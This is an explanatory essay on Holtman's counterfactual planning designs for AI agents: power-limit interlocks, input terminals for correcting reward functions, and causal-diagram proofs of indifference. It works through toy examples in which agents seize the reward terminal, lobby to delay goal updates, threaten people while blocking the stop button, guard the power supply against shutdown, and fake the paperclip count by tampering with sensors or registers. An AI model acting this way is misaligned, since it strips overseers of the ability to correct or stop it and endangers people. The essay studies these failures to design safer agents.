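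*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) bases its measure of power on how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. Such a measure might reveal general abilities that are of little use for making paperclips but would matter if people later gave the agent a different goal. But the designers would have to choose the reward functions, and the agent would have to do calculations it doesn't need for its own planning. A plan could also be very valuable under the agent's actual reward function without raising the average much, so the interlock would no longer be guaranteed to detect the plans that SI has a motive to pursue.

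The limit also depends on how accurate U_p is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies cases where one policy scores higher than another in a learned model but lower in the real environment. It proves that such cases are essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. A planner may therefore pick a plan that looks excellent in its model but works badly in reality.

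This often causes false alarms in the interlock. Suppose there are ten plans, each really worth 100, and L independently overestimates or underestimates each by 20 with equal probability. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is 120 unless L underestimates all ten. With U_max at 115, the interlock would stop this agent 1,023 times out of 1,024, even though the agent had gained no power. Designers might respond by raising U_max, but that would also let through some real increases in power.

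Underestimates are more dangerous. A real planner rarely finds the best plan, so U_p is only the value of the best plan it has found. The agent might also gain an advantage by accident that L didn't predict, but it can't deliberately pursue a gain it hasn't foreseen. Once L and the planner take the new ability into account, U_p rises, and the interlock checks it before the next action.

This protection requires the interlock to use the same estimate as the planner. If engineers gave the interlock a cruder estimate to save time, the agent could pursue a gain that the interlock did not detect. The same could happen in an agent that sometimes acts on trained habits instead of comparing plans.

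A power limit can also make up for a weakness of the short time horizon agent. Holtman notes that the diagrams make it easy to see how to combine the two designs in one agent. With N = 4, the factory agent that could raise its output by half at every step kept upgrading forever. The value of its best plan also grows by half at each step, reaching about 152 paperclips at the fourth. With U_max at 150, the interlock stops the agent at that step, before it has made any paperclips.

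## How can people change the agent's goal while it runs?

The interlocks can only stop the agent. If people find a mistake in the goal but still want the factory to run, they need a way to correct the reward function, preferably without starting again with an untrained agent. Holtman therefore adds an *input terminal*, which holds the current reward function and continuously sends it to the agent's compute core. Authorised people can enter a new function at any time.

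In Holtman's example, the owners want the agent to maximise human happiness but don't know how to write happiness as a formula. They start with a reward function that counts smiling people. After the agent finds an obvious loophole, they enter a second version that counts only smiling people who aren't on smile-inducing drugs, and they will probably enter a third version later.

The agent can apply a correction like this only if its world model includes the relevant information. It calculates rewards from the states the model predicts, so if the model contains nothing about who has taken which drug, the second version can't exclude anyone. People also have to be alive and free to use the terminal when they discover the loophole, and Holtman warns that they may not survive that long.

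*Corrigibility Transformation* gives three reasons why developers might want to change a goal after deployment. They may have specified it badly, for example by rewarding a chatbot for answers that users approve of, so that it learns to flatter them. The AI may have drawn the wrong lesson from its training examples, a mistake that shows only in new situations. The developers may also change their minds. An input terminal helps in all these cases as long as the fault is in the reward function. It can't repair a faulty learned prediction function L, because L contains no goal.

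Holtman imagines a terminal that accepts spoken instructions, such as "Never again take a shortcut by driving over the cat", instead of typed formulas. A program would then have to turn the sentence into a reward function, and it could make mistakes of its own.

The terminal can also have an emergency button that sends a reward function people prepared earlier. The agent then keeps planning, unlike the safety interlock agent, which ignores its plan and does nothing in stop mode. The emergency reward function may have loopholes too. If it gives 1 point for every step in which the machines stand still, the agent will switch them off, but it will also have a reason to keep people from restarting them. A function that always gives 0 is no better, because it makes every action equally good, including harmful ones. Designers would probably want a stop mode as well as the button.

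### The signal and everything else

To model the terminal, Holtman splits the state of the agent's environment into two nodes. I_t is the signal that reaches the compute core at step t, and its value is a reward function. X_t is everything else, including the factory, the people and the physical terminal. Typing in a new function is an event in X, and the resulting change in the signal is part of I. An agent with no incentive to influence the signal could therefore still have an incentive to use the terminal itself, for instance as scrap metal.

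The agent keeps separate records of the two, o^x and o^i, and learns a prediction function from each. L^x predicts what will happen in the factory and what people will do, and L^i predicts what the terminal will send. The reward for a step is

R_t = i_t(x_t, x_{t+1})

The right side takes whatever function the terminal is sending at step t and applies it to the change from x_t to x_{t+1}. If that function counts new paperclips and the stock rises from 500 to 510, the reward is 10.

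### An agent that rewrites its own goal

Holtman first builds an agent that plans with an accurate model of all this. The *factual input terminal agent*, or ITF, has the policy

π(o^i, i, o^x, x) = π*_f(i, x)

where f is a planning world with the same structure as the learning world. Signals can change there just as they can in reality, and the agent calculates each future reward with the function that it expects the terminal to be sending by then.

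The problem arises even when the agent has only two possible actions. Suppose the terminal is sending f_clips, which gives 1 point per new paperclip. A_clips makes 10 paperclips and leaves the terminal unchanged. A_huge makes no paperclips but enters a new function at the terminal, f_huge, which gives 10^10000 points per step whatever happens.

A_clips earns 10 points now and at most 10 at the next step. A_huge earns 0 now, because f_clips still applies, and 10^10000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, A_clips is worth at most 10 + 9 = 19 over the two steps and A_huge is worth 9 × 10^9999. ITF therefore chooses A_huge, and if its predictions are reasonably good, the action has the same effect in the real world.

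People would presumably try to stop it. But if ITF has only a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal and gets nothing if it loses, fighting still has an expected value of 9 × 10^9997 points. Fighting is better than making paperclips if the chance of success is above about 2 × 10^−9999. Adding a penalty to f_clips for hurting people would hardly help, because at a million points per person, hurting 500 guards would subtract only 500 million points.

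A cap on rewards reduces the agent's incentive to take control of the terminal but doesn't remove it. If no function can give more than 5,000 points per step, control of the terminal is worth 4,500 points after discounting, and a 1% chance of it is worth 45, which is still more than 19. A power limit would stop the agent as soon as it planned to enter f_huge, but wouldn't stop it if it planned to persuade people to award 1.2 points per paperclip instead of 1.

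### Delaying an update

Even an agent that can't touch the terminal has a reason to influence what people enter. In 2020, Holtman simulated this in a version of the car factory that has an input terminal instead of a button. People again act after step six unless the agent interferes. This time they replace the reward function R_P (2 points per petrol car, 1 per electric car) with R_E (minus 2 per petrol car, 1 per electric car).

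In each of the factory's 25 steps, the agent can still build one fewer car and lobby to delay the update. Holtman varied how long each lobbying action delays it. As in the earlier button experiments, the agent predicts the future by running a copy of the program that simulates its world. It has nothing to learn, so errors in a learned model can't explain what it does.

The baseline agent plans as ITF does, with an accurate forecast of the signal. It behaved as follows:

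| Delay per lobbying action | Lobbying actions | When people enter R_E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0 | after step 6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | after step 7 |
| 0.4 | 8 | after step 10 |
| 0.6 | 12 | after step 14 |
| 0.8 | 23 | after step 25 |
| 1 | 19 | after step 25 |
| 2 | 10 | never |
| 5 | 4 | never |

As with the button, the agent loses 2 points for each lobbying action and gains 10 for each step of delay. People act only at the end of a step, so when each action delays the update by 0.2 steps, one action is enough to move it from the end of step 6 to the end of step 7. Delaying it by another step would take five more actions. The agent would lose 10 points to gain 10 later, which isn't worthwhile because it discounts later rewards. At 0.4 steps per action, eight actions add up to 3.2 steps of delay, and the update comes after step 10. At 0.8 or more, it comes too late to affect any cars.

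The agent lobbies less often once its lobbying becomes very effective. At a delay of 5 steps per action, it lobbies in only four of the 25 steps, and people never correct its goal. Counting lobbying actions is therefore a misleading way to judge the danger, because it makes the agent with a delay of 0.8 steps per action look the most dangerous and the stronger agents look much less so.

### Scoring every step by the present signal

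Holtman's safer design is the *counterfactual input terminal agent*, or ITC. It acts in the same learning world as ITF and uses the same reward formula, but Holtman changes the arrows in the planning world.

A planning world starts from the present, so I_0 is the signal the terminal is sending now, and I_1, I_2 and so on are the signals it will send later. In ITF's planning world, an arrow runs from each signal to the reward for the same step. Holtman reroutes these arrows so that they all start at I_0, which means that the present function determines every future reward. Holtman also deletes the arrows from the signals to the decisions, so the agent in the planning world can't react to a change of signal. The policy becomes

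π(o^i, i, o^x, x) = π*_c(x)

where c is the altered planning world. The present signal i doesn't appear on the right because c already contains it, as the value of I_0.

A_clips is still worth at most 19 points over two steps. A_huge earns 0 now, and f_clips still determines the reward at the next step, so the agent can get at most 10 then, or 9 after discounting.

| | A_clips | A_huge |
|---|---|---|
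| ITF's planning world | at most 19 | 9 × 10^9999 |
| ITC's planning world | at most 19 | at most 9 |

ITC therefore makes paperclips. It may correctly predict that A_huge would change the signal to f_huge, but no reward in its planning world depends on the later signals. If it fought people for control of the signal, it would make fewer paperclips and earn no reward for the effort.

The idea of judging the future by the present reward function predates ITC; Everitt and colleagues diagrammed it in 2019 as a remedy for wireheading. A model-based agent simulates what would follow from each policy, then scores the results with its current or its initial reward function. With an input terminal, this choice matters because an agent that always used its initial function would also have no interest in changing the signal, but nobody could correct it. ITC instead reads the terminal again before making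 each plan.

The agent's prediction of its own actions after an update also matters. A car factory agent might score all 25 steps with R_P but correctly predict that it will switch to electric cars once people enter R_E. If it doesn't interfere, it expects to build petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for 19, worth 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310 points without discounting. If each lobbying action delays the update by one step, it can lobby 19 times and build petrol cars to the end, for 6 × 20 + 19 × 18 = 462 points. So it lobbies, even though it never uses R_E to score anything.

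ITC makes a second false assumption that prevents this. In its planning world, the agent keeps serving the current function even after people enter a new one. It therefore expects to build petrol cars for all 25 steps and earn 500 points, and each lobbying action would reduce that total by 2.

### When the update arrives

By step 6 of the car factory example, people have decided against petrol cars, and ITC may correctly predict that they are about to use the terminal. In its planning world, people enter R_E and the signal changes, but the agent keeps building petrol cars. It expects 400 points from the remaining 20 steps. In the real world, it builds ten more petrol cars, and then people enter R_E.

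At step 7, the compute core reads the new signal and builds a new planning world with R_E as I_0. Ten petrol cars would now lose 20 points and ten electric cars would earn 10, so the agent builds electric cars. It expects 190 points from the remaining 19 steps. It has no reason to restore R_P, because its new planning world uses R_E for all of those steps, whatever happens at the terminal.

The agent doesn't have to relearn how the factory works, because L^x doesn't depend on the reward function. The later signals affect nothing in ITC's planning world, so designers can leave them out, along with the record o^i and the function L^i, and the agent will still choose the same actions.

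Holtman ran the 2020 simulations with an earlier agent rather than ITC itself, but its *safety layer* uses a balancing term to produce exactly the same behaviour. The agent's *container* reward function is fixed and refers to a *payload* function that people can replace through the terminal. When they do, the container adds the reward the agent could still have earned under the old payload and subtracts the reward it can earn under the new one.

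Holtman illustrates the layer with a run of three steps. If there is no update, the agent builds petrol cars throughout and earns 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 points, ignoring discounting. If people enter R_E after the first step, the agent earns only 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 points from the cars. The balancing term adds (20 + 20) − (10 + 10) = 20, which brings the total back to 60. Lobbying would reduce one of the 20s to 18 and gain the agent nothing in return.

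With the safety layer, the agent didn't lobby at any of the strengths in the table. It built petrol cars for six steps, then people entered R_E and it built electric cars for the other 19. Lobbying is the agent's only way to interfere in this toy world, and people use the terminal only once. The agent did lobby some in a second toy world, where people attack the factory if the terminal seems broken.

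The layer leaves people in charge even when they are wrong. In Holtman's example, if people changed their minds about global warming and entered R_P again, the agent would go back to building petrol cars and wouldn't try to dissuade them.

### Investing for a goal that is about to change

Planning as though the goal will never change can be wasteful. In another simulation, Holtman gave the car factory agent one chance to stop production for a step and install more equipment for petrol cars, which would let it build 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The agent would lose 20 points by stopping production and then gain 12 extra points per step, so it would recover the loss after two steps if people still wanted petrol cars.

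When the chance to invest in new equipment came at step 3, the agent with the safety layer invested and used the equipment for three steps before the update. When the chance came at step 5, it used the equipment once. When the chance came at step 6, the agent still stopped production to install the equipment, but people entered R_E straight afterwards, so the agent never used it. The baseline agent invested only if it could at least break even before the update, but it also lobbied for more time.

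Holtman calls this *bureaucratic blindness* and compares the agent to a well-run government agency that hands out grants for solar panels. The staff may know that the scheme is failing and will soon end, but they apply the current rules until those rules change. Similarly, project teams in large companies often list cancellation as a risk but declare it out of scope, so they spend none of their budget on lobbying management to keep the project going.

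The comparison shows why an organisation might want this kind of blindness, but it understates the possible waste. An agency that knew its grant scheme would close next week probably wouldn't open a new office to run it, but ITC would if the office looked worthwhile under the present rules. The more often people update the goal, the more of these investments will go to waste.

If people know the date of a change in advance, they can avoid some of this waste by including the date in the current reward function. For example, the function could give 2 points per petrol car up to step 6 and subtract 2 per car after that. ITC would then plan for the change and wouldn't buy the equipment at step 6. It would also have no reason to lobby, provided that nobody could move the date and the agent couldn't tamper with the clock.

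This doesn't work for a decision that people haven't made yet. If the function takes away points "once people have decided against petrol cars", the agent again has a reason to influence the decision. The original car factory had a reward function of this kind, in which a button press marked the decision, and its agent lobbied to delay it.

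## What do the diagrams prove?

ITC turns down A_huge, and Holtman's 2020 agent never lobbied in the first car factory. But in a richer world an agent would have many other ways to influence its terminal, and nobody can examine them all. Holtman therefore wants a safety property that people can check by looking at the arrows in the planning world, regardless of what actions the agent has or what it has learned.

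### Indifference

Holtman calls this property *indifference*. Take a planning world p and one of its nodes, X. Make a copy of the diagram, called q, and replace the function above X with some other function F that takes the same inputs. Then find the best policy in each diagram. The agent is indifferent to X if the two best policies achieve the same expected utility, whichever F we choose:

U_p = U_q for every F

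We can test this on the paperclip example, assuming the agent can make 10 paperclips in each of two steps and γ = 0.9. Let X be I_1, the terminal's signal at the second step. In ITF's planning world, the best plan is to enter f_huge, which is worth 9 × 10^9999 points. If we replace the function above I_1 with one that always sends f_clips, entering f_huge no longer works and the best plan is worth 19. So ITF isn't indifferent to the signal. In ITC's planning world, the best plan is worth 19 whether I_1 is left unchanged or is always f_clips, always f_huge or the result of a coin toss.

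Nobody can try every possible F, so Holtman gives a rule that uses only the arrows. A node is *downstream of the policy* if a chain of arrows leads to it from a decision. It is on a *path to value* if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through the node to a reward. The agent is indifferent to any node that is downstream of the policy but not on a path to value.

To see why, suppose X is such a node. A chain of arrows leads from a decision to X, so no chain can lead from X to a reward, because the two together would form a path to value. The diagram can be read as a simulator that fills in each node from the nodes with arrows into it. This simulator never uses X to calculate a reward, either directly or through other nodes. Changing the function written above X therefore doesn't change what any policy earns, including the best one. Holtman calls the rule "almost a tautology".

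The rule needs both conditions. In ITC's planning world, no decision comes before I_0, so I_0 isn't on a path from a decision to value. But if we replace f_clips with f_huge there, the value of the best plan rises from 19 to 1.9 × 10^10000. So ITC is not indifferent to its present reward function. It leaves that function alone because no action in its planning world can change it.

### Breaking the paths

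ITC's planning world starts out as a copy of ITF's, in which these two chains lead from the first action through I_1 to a reward:

A_0 → I_1 → R_1

A_0 → I_1 → A_1 → X_2 → R_1

A_huge uses the upper chain, in which the action changes the signal and the signal changes how the agent scores the next step. In the lower chain, a new signal makes the agent act differently later, which changes what happens in the factory. Lobbying reaches the signal by a longer route, because the agent influences the people, who then use the terminal.

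Holtman breaks the upper kind of chain by rerouting the reward arrows to start at I_0, and the lower kind by deleting the arrows from the signals to the decisions. Rerouting alone would give us the car factory agent that scored every step with R_P but still lobbied, because it expected to switch to electric cars after the update.

A third kind of chain would run from the signal to the rest of the world and from there to a reward. Holtman's planning worlds have no arrow from the signal to the rest of the world, and the 2020 paper explicitly requires that a change in the signal affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A real installation could violate this condition if, for example, somebody connected a display to the compute core that showed people which function the core had received. Holtman notes that the 2020 learning agent stays indifferent even then, because its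 learned model leaves out any such influence. A display on the terminal is harmless, since the terminal is already part of the rest of the world.

Holtman turns the construction of ITC into a general recipe for making an agent indifferent to chosen nodes:

1. Draw the learning world, including the observational records.
2. Draw a planning world that copies the agent's environment, turn the policy nodes into decisions, and add rewards based on R.
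3. Find every path to value through the chosen nodes and break it by deleting or rerouting arrows. It's also fine to delete nodes, or to add new ones for the rerouted arrows to start from.
4. Define the agent by stating how its policy in the learning world uses the best policy from the planning world.

The third step always succeeds, but the resulting agent may be useless. Deleting all the rewards makes the agent indifferent to everything, including how many paperclips it makes. A less obvious mistake would be rerouting the reward arrows to a new node that always contains f_clips. Like ITC, the agent would then be indifferent to later signals, but it would also ignore every correction that people entered. ITC obeys its terminal because the compute core copies the real signal into I_0 before each plan. That copying is part of the agent's definition, and the path-to-value rule doesn't cover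 it.

### Incentives to control a variable

For detailed proofs, Holtman refers to the 2021 paper *Agent Incentives*, which uses the same test for a slightly different property. In that paper, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can earn reward by means of its influence on a variable. To check for one, start from an optimal decision and keep all its other effects, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

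E(U with X as it would be under d) ≠ E(U)

In ITF's planning world, the optimal action is A_huge. If we give I_1 the value it would have had after A_clips and keep everything else about A_huge the same, including the 10 paperclips the agent doesn't make, the plan's value falls from 9 × 10^9999 to 9. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the signal. In ITC's planning world, the optimal action is A_clips, and giving I_1 the value it would have had after A_huge leaves the plan's value at 19.

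Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a node exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that node to a reward. Without a chain, there is no incentive, whatever functions we write above the nodes. A chain means that some choice of functions produces an incentive, but the functions in a particular agent may not.

They also discuss an older concept, *value of control*, which is positive for a node if the agent would do better by choosing the function above that node. In ITC's planning world, I_0 has an enormous value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because the agent would gain enormously by setting it but can't. Holtman's indifference requires more than a zero value of control. If a factory's power supply never fails, the agent can't gain by choosing how the supply works, so the supply's value of control is zero. But the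 agent would lose paperclips if the supply became unreliable, so it isn't indifferent to the supply.

The 2021 theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but Holtman's planning worlds contain a long series of them. One solution, which Everitt and colleagues allow, is to treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) addresses multiple decisions directly. This is harder because an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens at 9-9, so the agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if it sets the first to 9.

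Carey shows that the arrows can still rule out an incentive. An analyst picks one decision, treats all the others as chance events, and looks for a chain of arrows from that decision through a given node to a reward. If there isn't one, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that node at that decision, however it acts at the others. The converse, that a chain always allows an incentive, has been proved only for diagrams with a single decision. Holtman's safety argument doesn't need the converse, and the simulator argument for indifference doesn't depend on the number of decisions.

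### What the rule doesn't cover

Indifference is a property of the planning world. One advantage of this is that the agent is indifferent from the moment someone switches it on. As Holtman pointed out in 2020, an agent can't reliably avoid breaking vases until it has learned how vases break, but it can be indifferent to a signal before it has learned anything.

But indifference doesn't protect the real terminal. Suppose the fastest way to run the paperclip machines happens to shake the terminal's cable loose. ITC would run them that way, although it gains nothing from the loose cable. Carey has a separate term for this, an *impact incentive*. It exists when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent benefits from the change. The arrows can't rule out an impact incentive when the variable and the rewards are both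 downstream of the decision, as the later signals and the rewards are in ITC's planning world.

Holtman considers defining indifference for the agent in the learning world too, using the reward function that makes any policy rational. But this indifference generally wouldn't be visible in the arrows of the learning world's diagram, so the design needs a second diagram.

The rule also depends on how the designers divide the world into nodes. ITC is indifferent to the later signals, but the terminal is part of X, which is on a path to value because it also contains the paperclips. The rule therefore can't exclude an incentive to take the terminal apart.

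A proof about the signal can't rule out an incentive to influence people either. Holtman proved a similar indifference property for the 2020 agent, but the agent still sometimes lobbied in the second toy world because it calculated a future in which people attacked the factory. The attack is an event in X, so such a proof doesn't cover it.

The rule doesn't apply at all to the stop button of the safety interlock agent, SI, because the button is part of the environment state S, which is on a path to value. Holtman's argument for SI is about the operating mode, which is missing from the planning world. We can restate part of that argument with the rule by adding the mode to the planning world, with arrows from the state to the mode but none from the mode to anything else. The mode is then downstream of the policy but not on a path to value, so SI is indifferent to it. This doesn't show that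 SI is indifferent to the button itself or to the people who press it.

Holtman claims that SI has no "direct incentive" to guard the button. The paper has 16 numbered definitions, including one for indifference, but none for "direct incentive", so the claim is informal. The closest result one can prove with the rule is probably indifference to the operating mode. Any other reason to guard the button counts as indirect, and designers have to look for those reasons case by case.

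### The same choices from a balancing term

To compare Holtman's 2020 agent with ITC, we can write its balancing term as a formula. Let V_R(s) be the most reward the agent could expect from state s if the reward function R applied forever. When people replace R with a new function R′, the term is

V_R(s) − V_R′(s)

Consider A_huge again over two steps, this time without discounting. The agent makes no paperclips in the first step and earns 0. In the second step, f_huge gives it 10^10000. The balancing term adds the 10 points it could have earned under f_clips and subtracts the 10^10000 it can earn under f_huge:

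10^10000 + 10 − 10^10000 = 10

A_huge is therefore worth 10 in total, and A_clips is worth 10 + 10 = 20, so the agent makes paperclips. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 9 and 19, as in ITC's planning world.

The cancellation works for any update. After a change from R to R′, the agent can expect V_R′(s) from the new function, and the balancing term turns this into V_R(s). Without a change, it expects V_R(s) anyway. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to any number of updates. The agent therefore always acts as though its present reward function will last forever, as Holtman proved in 2020. The ITC agent does the same by construction, so Holtman states that the two agents behave in exactly the same way.

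The 2020 paper already came close to ITC. Its learning agent normally learns to predict the signal, but Holtman remarked, without proof, that it would behave the same if it predicted that the signal would never change.

The match is exact only if the agent calculates the values exactly, and a real planner has to estimate them. If it estimated the value of f_huge 1% too low when calculating the balancing term, it would gain an extra 10^9998 points by entering f_huge. ITC never has to calculate what it could earn under f_huge, so it can't make this mistake.

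### From formulas to arrows

Holtman gave up balancing terms for a different reason: they were hard to draw. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they were meant to help people make better decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to work out what an AI agent has reason to observe or control. They proved their tests correct for single decisions and announced a second part on multiple actions and agents.

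In the second half of 2019, Holtman began looking for a way to draw agents with balancing terms in this notation. This was much harder than expected, because the arrows don't show the terms. Holtman developed and dropped several notations before using two diagrams for each agent and creating indifference without balancing terms, the two changes that led to counterfactual planning. Holtman chose the new notation mainly because it could also describe other safety mechanisms, such as the interlocks.

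For the input terminal, the diagrams made the agent's main safety property much easier to check. The 2020 paper needed pages of dense proofs to establish indifference, while a reader of ITC's diagram can see that no arrows lead from the later signals to the rewards. The diagrams didn't produce a better-behaved agent than the one Holtman already had.

Carey's thesis assesses how far this kind of reasoning can go. Its main success is unifying problems that researchers had treated separately. An agent that tampers with its reward and one that manipulates its users both have an incentive to control something they should leave alone, and the same test can detect both problems.

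But the test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. A chain that could earn the agent a millionth of a point looks the same as one that could earn it 10^10000. When analysing shutdown, Carey also found that safety often depends on exactly how one variable responds to another. An arrow from a stop button to an agent means that the button may have some effect, but it doesn't show that the agent stops every time.

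People also have to know the causal structure before they can draw it. This is less of a problem for counterfactual planning than for most uses of these diagrams, because the designers write the structure of the planning world themselves.

A more serious problem is that the same machine can pass or fail depending on how people draw it. Carey's example is Q-learning, a common model-free method. The agent learns to estimate the future reward for each combination of state and action, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the agent as maximising its real reward, the next state is on a path to value, so the agent may have an incentive to control it. If we draw it as maximising the stored estimate, which depends only on the present state and the action, the next state is no longer on the path and the incentive disappears from the diagram, although the machine's behaviour is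 unchanged.

Holtman's approach reduces this freedom, because the planning world specifies what the agent must calculate. But a learned estimate could bring the problem back. Suppose an engineer speeds up ITC by giving it an estimate of long-term reward, trained on the rewards the agent actually received in the car factory. States in which the terminal was broken might get higher estimates, because the agent kept earning 20 points a step for petrol cars in those states. ITC would then have a reason to break the terminal. A diagram that treated the estimate as an ordinary reward for the factory's state would still show no path through the signal to value.

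## What reasons to interfere remain?

Even when a diagram shows that an agent has no reason to control a signal, the agent may still gain by controlling people, who are part of its environment. Holtman's main example is coercion. A paperclip agent might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. If its learned prediction function L is accurate about human behaviour, the agent will predict that the threat is more likely to work once people can't reach the stop button. The agent then has an indirect incentive to block access to the button, even though the button has no effect on it in its planning world.

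### When a threat is worth making

We can add a threat to the factory where the safety interlock agent, SI, makes 10 paperclips a step for 10 steps. In this illustration, SI can spend step 1 blocking access to the button and threatening people, and it makes no paperclips in that step. With probability p the threat works, and people's labour doubles output to 20 a step. If the threat fails, output stays at 10. The plan is worth

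9 × 20 × p + 9 × 10 × (1 − p) = 90 + 90p

Leaving people alone is worth 100, so SI makes the threat if p is above 1/9. A power limit of 150 stops SI beforehand only if p is above 2/3.

| Chance that the threat works | Value of the plan | What SI does in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5 | makes paperclips |
| 50% | 135 | blocks the button and threatens people |
| 80% | 162 | nothing, because the power limit stops it |

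The dangerous threats are the middling ones, which are good enough to try but not good enough to trigger the interlock immediately. The interlock may still stop the agent later. Suppose a threat has an even chance of success. If people give in at once, SI expects 180 paperclips from the nine remaining steps, and the interlock stops it at step 2. But if people hold out until the end of step 3, the seven remaining steps yield at most 140 paperclips, and the interlock never stops the agent. A limit of 105 would narrow the dangerous range to threats with a chance of success between 1/9 and 1/6, but it would also shut the factory down after any harmless improvement of more than 5%.

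Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If L predicts that people would always press it in time, SI has no reason to try. The deterrent therefore depends on L reflecting how good the overseers are. A secret team of overseers might stop the agent in time, but it wouldn't discourage the agent from trying.

Designers could also penalise coercion directly. For example, a video system could detect when one of the agent's robots restrains somebody walking towards the input terminal, and the reward function could subtract points for it. Holtman thinks such a penalty may help as an extra layer, but nobody knows how to build a sensor that detects manipulation in general.

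### The people in the planning world

The people SI plans to threaten are models that its learning system has built. Holtman calls them the people in the planning world, as distinct from the people in the learning world, who are real if the agent operates in our world. The two groups may think alike, but their circumstances differ. In SI's planning world, people press a stop button and the agent keeps running. In the planning world of ITC, the counterfactual input terminal agent, they enter a new reward function and the agent keeps pursuing the old one.

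An accurate L may predict that people won't tolerate this. Holtman simulated this case in 2020 with a second version of the car factory. As before, people replace R_P, which rewards petrol cars, with R_E, which penalises them, after step 6 unless the agent lobbies for delay. In this version, they also react if the update doesn't work. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory, which permanently destroys the petrol-car equipment but leaves the electric-car equipment intact. Lobbying can delay the attack as well as the update.

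In the real factory, the attack never happens, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as people enter R_E. But the agent chooses its actions as though R_P will last forever, so it calculates a future in which it keeps building petrol cars after the update and people attack. After that attack, it could build only electric cars, which earn 10 points a step under R_P, while petrol cars earn 20. This gives the agent a reason to delay the attack, which it can do even before the update by delaying the update itself.

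| Delay per lobbying action | Lobbying after the update, in the calculated future | Lobbying before the update, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | no | no |
| 0.2 or 0.3 | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 1, 2 or 5 | yes | no |

Holtman finds it encouraging that the real lobbying disappears when the agent is very good at it. This seems to happen because such an agent can plan to do all its lobbying after the update, but by then the real agent has a new reward function and no reason to lobby. Suppose each lobbying action delays the attack by d steps. If the agent lobbies at every step after the update, it can stretch the three steps before the attack to 3/(1 − d) steps. That is 15 steps at d = 0.8, but the factory still has 19 steps to run after step 6, so the agent also needs to lobby before the update. At d = 1 the attack never gets any closer, so all the lobbying can wait until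 after the update. At d = 0.3 or less, an early lobbying action probably gains too little, too far in the future, to justify giving up 2 points now.

So the powerful agent still plans to manipulate people, and the real people are safe only because the agent can wait. If it could protect itself only by preparing in advance, for example by fortifying the factory before the update, greater power might well make its real behaviour worse. ITC makes the same choices as the 2020 agent, so it has the same problem.

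SI could run into a version of it too. In the paperclip factory, people press the button after step 2. Suppose L predicts that, when the machine ignores them, they will cut its power after step 4. SI then expects only 40 paperclips. If it could prevent the power cut by spending step 1 guarding the power supply, it would expect 90, so it does that. In reality, the button works and SI stops after step 2, but people can no longer cut the power as a backup. L also has to guess how people would react to being ignored, because the real agent always stops when somebody presses the button, so its record contains no examples.

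### When the hardware is useful

An agent can also damage its controls for reasons that have nothing to do with people. In 2019, Holtman gave the car factory agent a chance to press or disable its stop button at step 3, and varied how this affected the number of cars it built in that step. The agent left the button alone when interfering reduced output by 1%, was indifferent when output stayed the same, and interfered when output rose by 1%. In the last case, it was indifferent between pressing the button and disabling it. The agent had a balancing term that cancelled any gain or loss from the press itself, but not the value of the extra cars.

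The input terminal has the same weakness, because a paperclip agent could use it for spare parts or scrap metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap close by, so that dismantling the terminal would use more resources than it yielded. Designers can't write this directly into the planning world, because the learning system fills in those details. They have to arrange the real site this way and rely on L to represent it correctly, so Holtman suggests making the purpose of such arrangements obvious. If the nearby supply ran out, the agent would again have a use for the terminal.

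### Faking the paperclip count

The most valuable hardware may be the part that measures success. In Holtman's example, a sensor counts new paperclips and sends the number to the compute core's *input registers*, small stores that hold incoming data. The reward function reads the number there. If the planning world is detailed enough to include this equipment, the planner can raise its reward by making more paperclips, altering the sensor to report a higher number, or writing a higher number directly into the registers.

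Altering the registers is especially dangerous because the interlock software runs in the same core. The planner has no reason to protect the processor, because in the planning world its commands come from the planned policy whatever happens to the hardware. A robot in that world could crush everything between the input and output registers without interrupting the plan. In the real world, the agent might then crash or keep running without its interlocks.

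Encrypting the link between the sensor and the core would stop the agent from digging up the cable and feeding in false data, but Holtman points out that it could still attack either end. L might also happen to treat the core as something no physical attack can affect, which would leave the agent no motive to attack it. Designers can't count on this, particularly if they keep improving L. The power limit stops the agent when it finds a way to report an enormous count, but designers would rather have an agent that never chooses such a plan.

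#### Capping the reward

The first countermeasure is the cap of M on the reward for each step. With M at 5,000, as before, and γ at 0.99, the most the agent can ever earn by tampering is

B = 5,000 + 0.99 × 5,000 + 0.99² × 5,000 + … = 5,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 500,000

This bound holds however wrong L is, because it comes from the reward formula. But the bound alone doesn't make tampering unattractive. Making 10 paperclips a step forever without tampering is worth 1,000. If a failed attempt at tampering earns nothing, the agent will try it when it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of earning the full 500,000.

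A cap close to the factory's real output works much better. In 2020, Holtman proposed setting it at twice the output people expect over the next few months. For this factory, M would be 20 and B would be 2,000, so tampering would need a better than even chance of success. But the agent would gain nothing from making more than 20 paperclips a step, so people would have to raise the cap as the factory grows. Holtman would let them do this through an input terminal like ITC's. An agent that has reached its cap may also use its spare resources to make sure the count never falls below it.

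#### Guarding the core

The next measure is a *safety zone*, an area that physical sensors monitor like a burglar alarm. One zone surrounds the paperclip sensor and another surrounds the core. In the design from 2020, the core has its own building with about 5 metres of mostly empty space around it, and the sensors are mounted on the core itself. Anything that enters sets off an alarm for human responders and also costs the agent points:

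R = min(M, paperclip count) − β × B × breach

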